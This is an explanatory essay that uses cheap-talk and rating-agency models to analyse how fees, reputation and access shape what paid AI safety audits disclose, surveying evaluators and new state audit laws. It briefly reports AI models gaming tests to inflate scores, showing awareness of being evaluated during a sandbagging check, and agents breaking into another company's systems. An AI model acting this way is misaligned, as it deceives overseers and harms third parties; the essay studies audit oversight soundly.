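# Paid AI auditors as cheap talkers: how fees, reputation and access shape what a safety audit discloses

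## Who pays AI auditors, what they see and what they publish

In an AI safety audit, an outside body examines an AI system, or the company that builds it, and reports what it found. Most people who rely on the report cannot repeat the work, because regulators, business customers and insurers rarely get to run the unreleased model or read the company's internal documents, and members of the public almost never do. They have to decide how much of the conclusion to believe without checking it themselves.

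Economists have long studied the same problem in other trades. Rating agencies grade bonds for the companies that issue them, accountants audit the firms that hire them, and certifiers approve products for a fee. Game theory treats the reports in these settings as strategic: the expert considers who pays and who will read the report when deciding what to say, and readers take that into account. Nearly all of this theory concerns finance and product certification, so each time it is applied to AI, we have to check whether the AI case has the same features, the most basic of which is who pays whom.

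### The four steps of the game

A developer, the company whose AI system is to be audited, hires an auditor and often pays it. The auditor gathers evidence and reports. A receiver then acts on the report, such as a regulator that leaves a product on the market, a hospital that buys it, or an insurer that sets a premium.

The receiver wants to know the safety level, θ, which runs from 0 (as dangerous as a system can be) to 1 (as safe as it can be). Nobody observes θ directly, but the auditor sees a noisy signal of it. The signal's reliability, q, is the probability that it equals θ exactly. Otherwise, the signal is a random number between 0 and 1 that carries no information about θ. If all safety levels are equally likely beforehand, the signal reads 0.9 and q is 0.6, the auditor's best estimate is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. The 0.5 is the average safety level, which is the auditor's best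 estimate when the signal is pure noise. If q is 0.9 instead, the estimate rises to 0.86.

A single number only roughly captures the noise in real audit evidence. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives several examples. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, first estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a human about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers struck out successes the model had achieved by exploiting flaws in the tests. Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in deception by AI systems, checked whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose if high scores threatened its deployment. It did not, but in 52% of the samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it knew it was being evaluated, which makes the good result harder to interpret. When the UK's AI Security Institute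 let models use ten times as many tokens (units of text) on simulated cyberattacks, performance rose by up to 59%. A small token budget therefore biases a test towards understating dangerous capabilities.

How the auditor uses the signal depends on the kind of report it can send. Cheap talk is a report that is free to send and that the receiver cannot check. For example, a waiter can freely recommend the fish, and the diner cannot inspect the kitchen. In a verifiable disclosure, the sender may stay silent but cannot falsify, because the receiver can check. A job applicant can leave a poor exam result off her application, but if she attaches the certificate, the employer can confirm it with the school. A report under commitment follows a rule that the sender bound itself to before seeing the evidence. An exam board that announces in advance that 70 marks earn an A cannot later lower the threshold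 for a favoured student.

One audit report can combine cheap talk, verifiable evidence and partial commitment. The statement that a model poses no serious risk is cheap talk to readers as long as the evidence for it stays under a confidentiality agreement. A test log is verifiable if outsiders can rerun the tests. A contract that obliges the auditor to publish whatever it finds is a partial commitment, because it leaves the wording open.

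### What an audit ought to be, and what exists

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors of the leading developers should verify specific claims, such as how much computing power a training run used, and evaluate the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require deep, secure access to non-public information. They define "frontier" systems as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best available. In their view, the audit should cover the whole company, including its information security, its internal use of its own models and how it makes safety decisions. It should also address deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, theft or tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

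Brundage and colleagues write that frontier AI auditing does not yet exist by that definition, although they count METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits at the lowest of their four proposed assurance levels. Most outside evaluators get the same access as an ordinary user. Testing rarely lasts more than a few weeks and often lasts only days. The results describe a system at one point in time, while developers keep changing it. Assessors look mostly at models and seldom at the organisations behind them, and participation is voluntary. Brundage and colleagues also find that evaluators mostly take measurements and rarely verify claims, partly because developers have made few claims specific enough to verify.

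The finding most relevant to the game is that each developer and evaluator negotiate their own contract and keep its terms confidential, so regulators and the public seldom learn what the evaluator was free to examine or publish. A reader who does not know the terms cannot tell whether an audit found no problems or a bad result was withheld under the contract.

Some of the paper's authors work at METR, Apollo Research and AVERI (the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which Brundage heads), all of which carry out assessments. The authors relied on their own experience where the published literature had gaps. They are well placed to know what the contracts look like, but some of them also have an interest in more auditing.

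### Who takes money from developers

Assessment organisations get their money from a mixture of philanthropy and payments from frontier developers, according to Brundage and colleagues. The organisations' own statements show that they set different limits on what they accept from developers.

METR is funded by donations and says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. METR's *Featured Research* states that it also takes no compensation for its risk assessments. It does accept "significant free tokens" (free use of models) from developers, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Its rules on donors have tightened. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, Barnes, METR's founder, wrote that it was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies within certain limits. METR now says it cannot accept donations from employees of frontier companies or at their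 direction.

AVERI has a similar policy. According to MINT Research's newsletter *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, it refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives but accepts credits from six companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, for using their models.

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair pay and says that Apollo generally asks the parties it works for to pay the market rate. Apollo turns down work where the pay depends on the outcome, which rules out one form of contingent fee (a payment that rises with the rating or falls due only if the report appears). It also refuses grants and investments from organisations that it evaluates, and it recuses staff with a financial interest in them. These rules address conflicts of interest within a single engagement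 well, but they do less about the wish to be hired again. Apollo's commercial stake in its relations with AI companies has also grown since it wrote them. In January 2026, it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission (Apollo Research, 2026). It raised money from investors and set up a separate team to sell tools for monitoring AI agents, with companies at the frontier of building or using such agents as the first customers. A developer could then be both the subject of an evaluation and a prospective buyer of Apollo's software.

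*We are committed to transparency* describes a middle position taken by a third nonprofit, FAR.AI. The organisation charges for-profit developers market rates where practical, arguing that free work would subsidise private companies, and caps that income at 10% of its total revenue. The cap limits how much revenue FAR.AI could lose by displeasing any one developer.

Government institutes are further removed from the market. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* gives the institute's mission as equipping governments with an empirical understanding of how safe these systems are, so its main audience is the state rather than a client. Brundage and colleagues put the institute's funding at £66 million a year and its technical staff at over 100. They describe its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as having far fewer resources.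 The UK institute also helps fund METR.

### Who controls publication, and what readers get

The terms of METR's work have changed considerably. It first tested GPT-4 and Claude entirely under non-disclosure agreements, and had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR asked people not to call that work an audit.

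METR obtained much better terms for a pilot in February and March 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running on their own without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and to non-public information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which none of the companies had the right to approve. Under some earlier arrangements, METR had to submit its reports for review and approval.

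The companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR flagged a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. Companies could leave without notice at any point before approving such information for the report, which makes it harder to infer bad news from a company's absence. An employer can draw a conclusion from a missing exam certificate because she knows that every applicant sat the exam, but a reader of METR's report cannot tell whether a fifth company began the exercise and dropped out.

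METR is unusually open about how these pressures affect its own conduct. It says that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, that it set a relatively high bar for pushing back on redactions, and that it tried not to invite salient comparisons between companies. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the core assessment. It stands by its conclusions, but nobody has measured how much the omissions changed readers' impressions. Although METR took no fee, an evaluator that needs companies to invite it back still has something to lose. Of the 22 risk assessments listed on its site, 19 were partnerships with the companies concerned, and the three without company involvement all dealt with the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen.

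Developers can also shape a report by settling its scope beforehand. In August 2026 METR published an independent review of an incident in which OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The reviewers spent six days on OpenAI's premises. MINT Research reports that the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training. A report with a restricted scope can be accurate and unsoftened and still leave out what the developer would least like to discuss.

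The public learns less from other audits. FAR.AI keeps the right to publish insights that reveal nothing confidential and says it has turned down contracts that restricted its rights, but it often cannot comment on its tests of unreleased models. AVERI ran a pilot on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in which Google could not see the test questions and AVERI could not see the model's internal parameters. AVERI gave Google the results in a confidential report, and the public received an account of the method but no safety score. Outside findings most often reach readers through system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model. Brundage and colleagues find that these cards vary widely, often leave out the methods, and sometimes do not name the evaluator.

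OpenAI has proposed that reports on outside evaluations should state the claim being tested, the exact system and set-up, the budget, and the checks for distorted results. This would make some of the reports' content easier to verify, and so less like cheap talk. But such evaluators examine OpenAI itself, and its proposal makes an exception for security and confidentiality.

### What the new laws require

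Illinois has gone furthest in making voluntary assessments mandatory. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which became law on 6 July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). It is the first American law to require such audits, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The audits start on 1 January 2028 and apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

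A brief by the technology vendor Carahsoft sets out the law's terms. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer. Within 30 days, a summary and a redacted report must be published and sent to the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. According to Carahsoft, the audit tests whether the developer follows its own safety framework, whereas Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks* described the bill as testing compliance with the law itself. If Carahsoft is right, a developer with a modest framework could pass more easily than one with a demanding framework, and readers of the summary would need to know how demanding the framework was.

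Under SB 315, the developer can no longer choose whether an audit happens or whether any report is published, but it still hires the auditor. The ban on financial interests would stop an auditor from owning shares in the developer. It presumably does not cover the audit fee, since otherwise no developer could hire an auditor.

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, and Senate Bill 813, which sets out how outside organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, according to CIO Dive. Under AB 1405, according to a summary CalMatters published before the signing, a registered auditor may not prevent its employees from whistleblowing or retaliate against them. A state agency can investigate violations, remove an auditor from the registry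 and refer the case to the Attorney General. The risk of removal gives auditors a self-interested reason to resist a client, but its strength will depend on how often the agency investigates, and the agency has no record yet.

### Where the models apply

Seller-pays, in which the audited party pays the auditor, is therefore one arrangement among several. Apollo Research and FAR.AI operate this way when they work for developers, and most audits under the Illinois law probably will too. Developers do not pay METR, AVERI or the government institutes, at least not in cash. Others have proposed that insurers, regulators or an industry-wide levy should pay for audits, and Brundage has raised the idea of a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select".

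The economic models of paid experts apply only where money or future work comes from the audited company. They closely fit a consultancy that earns a fee and hopes for a second contract. They partly fit METR, because no fee influences its report, but free use of the models and the prospect of future access do, and the developer controls both. A state institute with its own budget depends less on the developer's goodwill, though where access is voluntary it also needs the developer's permission to return.

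## Why a report that cannot be proved comes out in broad bands

An auditor that depends on a developer's goodwill may want readers to believe a system is slightly safer than it is, and readers can guess this. When the auditor's report is cheap talk, readers should not take it at face value, but they can still learn something from it.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that an informed party whose report cannot be proved divides the possible values into intervals and, in effect, reveals only which interval contains the truth. The closer the two sides' interests are, the more the receiver can expect to learn. Kono and Kandori (2021) later found mistakes in one of the proofs and corrected them, and the theorem still holds.

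The model covers any informed sender and any receiver. Applying it to AI audits means assuming that one number captures a system's safety and that readers know the size of the auditor's bias. The second assumption is strong when the auditor's contract is confidential.

### Why exact scores unravel

In the simplest version, all safety levels θ between 0 and 1 are equally likely beforehand, and the auditor observes θ exactly. The receiver acts on the expected safety level given the report. The receiver wants this estimate to equal θ, while the auditor wants it to equal θ + b, where b is the auditor's bias. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the estimate and the value that side wants.

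Take b = 0.05, and suppose readers believe whatever score they see. An auditor that finds a safety level of 0.60 will report 0.65 and get the estimate it wants. Once readers learn to subtract 0.05, a report of 0.65 produces an estimate of 0.60, so the auditor reports 0.70 instead. Readers then subtract 0.10, and the auditor reports 0.75. Whatever discount readers apply, the auditor gains by adding another 0.05, so exact scores never acquire a stable meaning.

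Readers can believe a report in broad bands because the auditor cannot use it to exaggerate slightly. Suppose the auditor can only report "low" or "high", and readers respond with estimates of 0.2 and 0.7. If the system's true value is 0.30, the auditor would like readers to estimate 0.35. "Low" falls short of that by 0.15 and "high" overshoots it by 0.35, so the auditor truthfully reports "low".

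*Lecture 4* of an MIT course (Wolitzky, 2024) gives a short proof that every equilibrium of this game consists of such bands. In an equilibrium, neither the auditor nor the reader can gain by changing strategy alone. The proof shows that any two estimates the auditor can lead the reader to make must differ by more than a fixed minimum, which depends on the bias, so only a limited number fit on the scale.

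### Where the boundaries fall

Let t be the boundary between two neighbouring bands, s the bottom of the lower band and u the top of the upper one. A reader who knows only the band estimates its midpoint, which is (s + t)/2 for the lower band and (t + u)/2 for the upper. An auditor whose system lies exactly at t must find the two reports equally good. If it preferred the upper one, so would an auditor with a system just below t, and the boundary would not hold. The estimate it wants, t + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints:

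t + b = (s + 2t + u)/4

Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives

u − t = (t − s) + 4b

Each band is 4b wider than the one below it. If the lowest band has width w and there are N bands, the widths run from w to w + 4(N − 1)b, and together they must fill the scale:

Nw + 2N(N − 1)b = 1

The lowest band must have some width, so N bands are possible only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1

For b = 0.05, the left-hand side is 0.6 with three bands and 1.2 with four, so there can be at most three bands. Their widths are about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53, with boundaries near 0.13 and 0.47. Readers estimate 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73, depending on which band the auditor reports.

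The bands get wider towards the top because the auditor is tempted only to overstate. At a boundary between bands, it will avoid the higher report only if that report would make readers rate the system even higher than the auditor wants. A wide band has this effect because its midpoint is far above the boundary. The safest systems therefore share the widest band, so systems at 0.48 and 0.99 receive the same report and readers put both at 0.73. A developer that improves its system from 0.5 to 0.9 gets the same report as before, while one that improves from 0.1 to 0.2 gets a higher one.

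The variance, or average squared error, of the readers' estimate measures their remaining uncertainty. With no report, it is 1/12, or about 0.083, a typical error of 0.29. Within a band of width w, it is w²/12, and the system falls into that band with probability w, so the average over all bands is the sum of the cubed widths divided by 12. For the three bands here, that is about 0.016, a typical error of 0.13. The report removes about four-fifths of the original variance, and almost 80% of what remains comes from the top band. Three equal bands would reduce the variance to 0.009, but the auditor would not always report them truthfully. An auditor with a system just below one-third would want readers to estimate 0.38, so it would report the middle band, whose midpoint of 0.50 is closer to 0.38 than the bottom band's 0.17.

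The table gives the finest set of bands at several levels of bias.

| Bias b | Most bands possible | Width of the top band | Remaining variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.26 | 0.003 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.49 | 0.013 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.53 | 0.016 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.65 | 0.026 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.74 | 0.035 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.083 |

A bias of a quarter of the scale already leaves room for only one band, which is the same as no report.

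Readers know about the auditor's bias and allow for it, so their estimates average 0.5, as the true levels do. Both sides are still worse off because the report is less detailed. At b = 0.05, the auditor's expected loss is the remaining variance plus b², or about 0.018. If it could report exact scores that readers believed, its loss would be b² alone, or 0.0025. The auditor would therefore gain if it could prove its findings, even though it would have to give up exaggerating. Readers who underestimate the bias are worse off than this calculation suggests, because the auditor can mislead them as well as being vague.

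### When readers stop listening

With a bias of 0.05, an equilibrium can have one, two or three bands. The one-band equilibrium, which game theorists call babbling, exists in every cheap-talk game. If readers ignore audit reports, the auditor has no reason to make them informative, and if the reports are uninformative, readers are right to ignore them.

There are reasons to expect the equilibrium with the most bands. Crawford and Sobel showed that, under some further assumptions, both sides prefer it, judged before the auditor has seen any evidence. Wolitzky describes another reason, a test that Chen, Kartik and Sobel proposed in 2008. The test concerns an auditor that has found the worst possible system, θ = 0. If this auditor would rather admit that than send its equilibrium report, the equilibrium looks fragile, because readers would have no reason to doubt such an admission from an auditor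 with an upward bias.

With b = 0.05, that auditor wants an estimate of 0.05, and confessing produces an estimate of 0, a miss of 0.05. Under babbling, the estimate is 0.5 and the miss is 0.45, so it would confess. With two bands, the lower estimate is 0.2 and the miss is 0.15, so it would still confess. With three bands, the lowest estimate is 0.067 and the miss is under 0.02, so it would not confess, and only this equilibrium passes the test.

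The test picks one equilibrium, but real readers may not reach it. The formal case for the test relies on assumptions such as a small chance that the sender just tells the truth and the receiver takes the message at face value. AI auditing is young, and readers have few past reports to learn from about what a phrase like "low risk" means, so two bands or none seem entirely possible even when the bias would allow more.

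### Noisy evidence makes the bands wider

Real auditors see only a noisy signal of θ. If the signal has reliability q, their best estimate is q times the signal plus (1 − q)/2. The signal can take any value from 0 to 1, but the estimate can only fall between (1 − q)/2 and (1 + q)/2, a range of width q. At q = 0.5, the auditor's estimate is 0.25 after the most alarming evidence and 0.75 after the most reassuring.

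The bias b stays the same when the range narrows from 1 to q. Each band must still be 4b wider than the last, but the bands now have to fit into a width of q. Dividing the widths and the bias by q gives the original problem with b/q in place of b, so N bands are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b/q < 1.

With a bias b of 0.05, a report can have three bands if the evidence is perfect. At q = 0.5, the ratio b/q is 0.1, which allows two bands. At q = 0.2, the ratio is 0.25, just too high for two bands, so only babbling is possible. Readers then learn nothing from the report, even though the auditor's estimates still vary between 0.4 and 0.6.

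When evidence is weak, the auditor therefore knows less and also passes on a smaller share of what it knows. At q = 0.5, a fully honest auditor would reduce readers' variance from 0.083 to 0.0625, but the two bands, with a boundary at an estimate of 0.40, reduce it only to 0.070. Measured by variance, the auditor passes on about 63% of what it knows, compared with 81% when its evidence is perfect.

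The division by reliability does not depend on this particular kind of noise. *Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) uses bell-shaped (normal) distributions for both the truth and the error. When lying carries no penalty in its model, the boundary condition has the same form, and the bias counts for more as the signal becomes less reliable. The cap on the number of bands, however, depends on the distribution. The paper cites a 2021 result by Kazikli and colleagues that any number of bands is possible with normal distributions. Bands still widen upwards, so the additional ones lie far down the lower tail, where there are hardly any systems, and add little information.

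Imprecise evidence can also help readers. Suppose the auditor's tests reveal only which tenth of the scale a system lies in, but always correctly. Its estimates are 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and so on. With a bias of 0.05 and an estimate of 0.25, the auditor wants readers to believe 0.30, which is equally far from 0.25 and the next step up, 0.35. It gains nothing by exaggerating, so it can truthfully report all ten steps. An auditor with the same bias that knows the exact level can credibly report only three bands. *Coarse Information Design* (2023) gives the general condition that truthful messages must lie at least twice the bias apart. A test that sorts systems correctly into a few classes may therefore serve readers better than one with finer results, provided the auditor knows no more than the class.

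So far we have assumed that the auditor gets its evidence for free. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Pei, 2015) lets the sender choose which information to pay for, and finds that the sender passes on everything it gathers. An audit of this kind would be truthful but still vague, because the auditor would have little reason to pay for a closer inspection if nobody would believe the details.

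### An auditor that always wants the top rating

With the limited bias considered so far, an auditor with a bias of 0.05 and a system at 0.2 wants readers to think 0.25, not 0.9. An auditor whose sale or fee depends on the rating may prefer a higher estimate to a lower one, however dangerous the system is. If two reports led to different estimates, such an auditor would always send the more favourable one. Readers would expect this and give that report no weight, so the auditor cannot convey anything on a single scale.

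Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2010), in *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, found that the result changes when the expert knows about two or more things. Suppose an auditor has scored how well a system resists misuse for cyberattacks and for biological weapons, and each score is independently and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The auditor wants the sum of readers' two estimates to be as high as possible, but reports only which score is higher. Readers then estimate two-thirds for the stronger area and one-third for the weaker. The sum is 1 whichever report they get, so the auditor gains nothing by lying.

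If the auditor cares four times as much about the cyber estimate, a plain comparison breaks down because the auditor would always claim that cyber was the stronger area. The dividing line between the two reports has to tilt until both are equally attractive to the auditor. Here, it would have to report "relatively strong on biology" whenever the biology score exceeds 0.5 by more than about 0.36 times the amount by which the cyber score exceeds 0.5. (A score below 0.5 counts as a negative amount.) After that report, readers estimate cyber at 0.44 and biology at 0.74. After the opposite report, they estimate cyber at 0.56 and biology at 0.26. Four times the cyber estimate plus the biology estimate is 2.5 in both cases, so the auditor has no reason to prefer either report. Praising cyber, the area the auditor wants to promote, raises readers' estimate of it much less than praising biology raises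 their estimate of biology. Chakraborty and Harbaugh use the same weights for a news network that knows about two political scandals and would rather play up one of them.

With more risks, the auditor can make more comparisons. Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that if the auditor's payoff is a weighted sum of the estimates, it can reveal every dimension except that sum. A reader could learn nearly the whole profile of a system's strengths and weaknesses and still not know whether it is safe overall. This would help a hospital decide which safeguards to add, but it would not be enough for a regulator to decide whether to allow the release.

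The auditor may also prefer not to compare. Suppose a regulator blocks a system if any single risk looks too high, so only the lowest estimate counts. In the example with equal scores, silence leaves both estimates at one-half, while either comparison lowers one to one-third. The comparison is still an equilibrium, but it leaves the auditor worse off than saying nothing. Wolitzky doubts whether such equilibria are reasonable, because they violate the sender's "right to remain silent".

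An expert can also gain credibility by making its favourite message less informative, as Lipnowski and Ravid (2020) describe in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*. In their example, a think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms, exactly one of which is good, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The lawmaker adopts a reform only if he is at least 75% confident in it, and at exactly 75% he is undecided. The think tank gets a payoff of 2 if he adopts the second reform, 1 if he adopts the first and 0 if he adopts neither. It cannot credibly reveal the good reform every time, because it would name the second even when the first was good.

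Instead, the think tank recommends the second reform whenever that reform is good, and also a third of the time when the first is good. After that recommendation, the lawmaker is exactly 75% confident that the second reform is good, and he follows the recommendation half the time. The think tank's expected payoff from recommending the second reform is then 1, the same as from recommending the first, so it has no reason to depart from this pattern. An auditor's highest grade could keep some value in the same way, because readers would know that it sometimes went to systems that had not earned it and would act on it only some of the time.

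The weak point of all these constructions is that the expert must be exactly indifferent between its messages. Wolitzky observes that if the expert had even slight private preferences over the outcomes, those preferences, rather than the truth, would seem to determine what it said. Levy and Razin, in *Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, argue that when the conflict of interest is large, informative equilibria rest on knife-edge assumptions, however many dimensions there are. Chakraborty and Harbaugh reply in part by showing that the expert can still convey some information if it probably has the preferences that readers expect, or if there are only a few possible types of expert and more dimensions than types.

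The disagreement matters for AI audits because readers cannot correct for how the auditor weighs one risk against another unless they know the weighting, and confidential contracts usually keep them from knowing it. A comparison between risks is probably still more useful than an overall grade from the same auditor, but it is far from proof.

### What people and language models do when they play the game

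*Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (Cai and Wang, 2006) tested the Crawford–Sobel model in the laboratory. As the theory predicts, senders transmitted less information when their preferences diverged further from the receivers'. Average payoffs were very close to those in the most informative equilibrium, but senders consistently revealed more of the truth than the theory allows.

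Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, ran the game with eight large language models as senders. Each model saw a number between 0 and 1, its own bias and the payoff rule, then sent one message. The researchers collected 39,569 messages across biases of 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12, and scored how much the messages revealed from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). At a bias of 0.12, the most informative equilibrium scores 0.18, but the models averaged 0.82, excluding Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16% of its messages. Telling the models to maximise their payoff instead of being honest made almost no difference.

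The models mostly stated the true number plus their bias, so any reader who knows the bias can recover it. When the researchers told them how many bands the equilibrium has, Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct band in 84–99% of its messages and GPT-5.5 did so in 65–80%, while the four models without extended reasoning almost never did. Gemini and GPT-5.5 may have been recalling a textbook formula, as Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge. The larger limitation is that the receiver was a statistical procedure that the researchers fitted to each model's messages afterwards. This procedure corrected for any constant exaggeration, so vagueness would only have lowered the sender's payoff. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how a sender behaves when it can gain from being vague.

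People's tendency to reveal more than the theory predicts is better evidence that its bands are too broad. Bertomeu and Cheynel cite several experiments in which people gave up money to avoid lying or deceiving someone. If an auditor's staff feel the same way, or if a false report carries some risk of a penalty, the auditor has a reason not to lie that the theory leaves out. But laboratory subjects play for small stakes and have no client to keep, so the effect may not be the same size at an audit firm.

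Even a small penalty for lying can greatly change the theory's prediction. Bertomeu and Cheynel add one that grows with the square of the gap between the report and what the agreed language prescribes, and a second penalty for leaving the receiver with wrong beliefs. In the game with exact scores, the auditor kept adding another 0.05 because there was no penalty for doing so. With the lying penalty, each further step adds a larger penalty than the last, so the exaggeration stops at a predictable amount and readers can subtract it. As the penalty rate shrinks towards zero without reaching it, the report becomes fully informative. The exaggeration also grows without limit, roughly doubling each time the rate halves, and so does the sender's total expected penalty. Bertomeu and Cheynel warn against taking this limit literally, since the sender would probably refuse to report at all. The result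 also requires a scale with no upper end. On a scale with a highest grade, auditors of the safest systems have no room left to exaggerate, so readers may again be unable to tell those systems apart.

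## How the developer's payment biases the report, and what a fixed fee changes

The band model takes the auditor's bias b as given, but in a paid audit, part of that bias can come from the developer's payment. Nobody appears to have published a formal model of a paid AI auditor that sees noisy safety evidence and sends a report readers cannot check. The relevant models mainly describe credit rating agencies, though some describe product inspectors, and some of their assumptions fit AI audits badly.

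The closest models of AI oversight address other problems. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market of private regulators that AI companies hire to show that they meet government safety targets. These regulators choose how hard to look for unsafe behaviour, but they do not grade it. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) proposes a scheme for vetting "skills", the add-on packages that extend what an AI agent can do. Auditors vote on whether a skill is malicious, and an auditor that votes against the majority forfeits more than it could have earned by voting with the majority. Honest voting is profitable under the analysis's assumptions that the other 19 auditors vote truthfully and that bribes are smaller than the reward. Someone reading a single auditor's report has no majority vote to check it against.

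*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates six AI developers, an evaluator, and the customers, funders and regulator around them. In a variant where the developers have captured the evaluator, market concentration moved in opposite directions depending on whether language models or fixed rules made the decisions. The language-model result rests on two runs, and neither result is strong enough to establish an effect.

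### From money to bias

Suppose the auditor gains κ for each unit by which its rating raises readers' estimate of the safety level. It also loses λ times the squared gap between that estimate and the truth. The λ term covers whatever makes an inaccurate report costly to the auditor, such as lost reputation, legal liability or its staff's dislike of misleading people. If readers' estimate is m, the auditor's payoff is

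κm − λ(m − θ)²

Pushing m up a little further brings in κ per unit and costs 2λ(m − θ) per unit. The auditor wants to push until the two are equal, which happens at

m = θ + κ/(2λ)

The bias b is therefore κ/(2λ). If the evidence is noisy, the auditor's best estimate replaces θ, and the bias stays the same.

With κ = 0.1 and λ = 1, the bias b is 0.05, which allows at most three bands. Halving κ cuts the bias to 0.025 and allows four bands, with widths of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Readers' remaining variance then falls by about half, from 0.016 to 0.008. Doubling λ has the same effect. If κ rises to half of λ, b reaches 0.25 and the report gives readers no information, even if the auditor cares a good deal about accuracy.

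Only the part of the payment that varies with the rating enters the formula. A fixed fee, however large, adds the same amount to the auditor's payoff from every possible report, so it drops out. The simplest argument for fixed fees is that they set κ to zero, which removes the bias.

### Why an agency with divided interests uses few grades

Goel and Thakor (2015), in *Information reliability and welfare*, model a rating agency with similarly divided interests. The agency gives some weight to both the issuing firm's goals and investors' goals, which differ. It wants to inflate its ratings, but it prefers an unbiased rating to one inflated by more than a certain threshold.

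In the example with κ = 0.1 and λ = 1, that threshold is κ/λ, or 0.1. If a system's safety level is 0.60 and readers believe it is 0.70, the auditor earns an extra 0.01 and loses 0.01 because of their error, so it is no better off than if they had believed 0.60. It is worse off if they believe anything above 0.70.

Coarse grades rely on this limit, as the bands do, because moving a bond up one wide grade usually overstates its quality by more than the agency wants. Goel and Thakor offer this as the answer to the old puzzle of why agencies sort bonds into a few categories when credit quality varies continuously.

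The coarseness reduces welfare in their model. In the AI example, for instance, a hospital that would buy only systems above 0.8 cannot pick them out of a top band that runs from 0.47 to 1. Goel and Thakor also find that competition among agencies can make ratings even coarser. Competition could do this in AI auditing by giving an auditor worried about losing its client to a rival more to gain from a generous report, which raises κ.

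### Fixed, public and secret payments

Goel and Thakor treat the agency's stake in the seller's profit as fixed and do not model contracts. Kovbasyuk (2022), in *Seller-paid Ratings*, does model the contract. A seller hires a rater, which privately learns how good the product is and publishes a rating. The seller then sets a price, buyers decide how much to buy, and later they discover what the product was worth. The rater earns what the contract promises. It also gains followers when its rating serves buyers well and loses them when it serves them badly.

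A fixed fee makes this rater too cautious, because a higher rating lets the seller charge more, which gives buyers a worse deal on the same product and loses the rater followers. In convenient units, and ignoring discounting, a product worth 0.60 with an accurate rating sells for 0.30 and leaves each buyer a net gain of 0.045. If the rater could convince buyers that the product was worth only 0.40, the price would drop to 0.20 and each buyer would gain 0.060, despite buying less. A rater on a fixed fee always wants buyers to believe that a product is worth two-thirds of its true value.

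Buyers anticipate the understatement, so exact ratings fail here too. Wide bands also fail in this model, because a rater whose finding falls exactly on the boundary between two bands always prefers the lower one, so no boundary can hold. Under a fixed fee, every product therefore gets the same rating and buyers learn nothing.

A payment that rises with the rating can offset the rater's caution. If buyers can see the payment schedule, the rater can report exactly what it found. But the seller has to pay for this, and Kovbasyuk assumes that competition forces the rater to offer the terms that suit the seller best. The rater then gives every product below a threshold the same free grade, which is in effect a rejection, and gives products above it exact ratings at prices that rise with the rating. Those prices are roughly proportional to the seller's revenue, much as real agencies charge 0.03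 to 0.04% of the proceeds to rate corporate bonds.

If buyers trusted exact ratings, the seller could secretly offer the rater more for the highest one, and buyers would still trust it because they couldn't see the offer. Buyers foresee this, so exact ratings lose their credibility. Wide grades can survive because a secret bonus for a wide grade is expensive. The seller has to pay it for every product in the grade, and buyers value the grade only at its average.

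How much information survives depends on how strongly the rater cares about its followers, which Kovbasyuk sums up in one number. If that number is 0.4, his formulas give these results:

| Payment | Most detail possible | What a competitive rater offers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | One grade for everything | One grade for everything |
| Rises with the rating, public | Exact ratings | One free grade up to 0.6, exact ratings above it |
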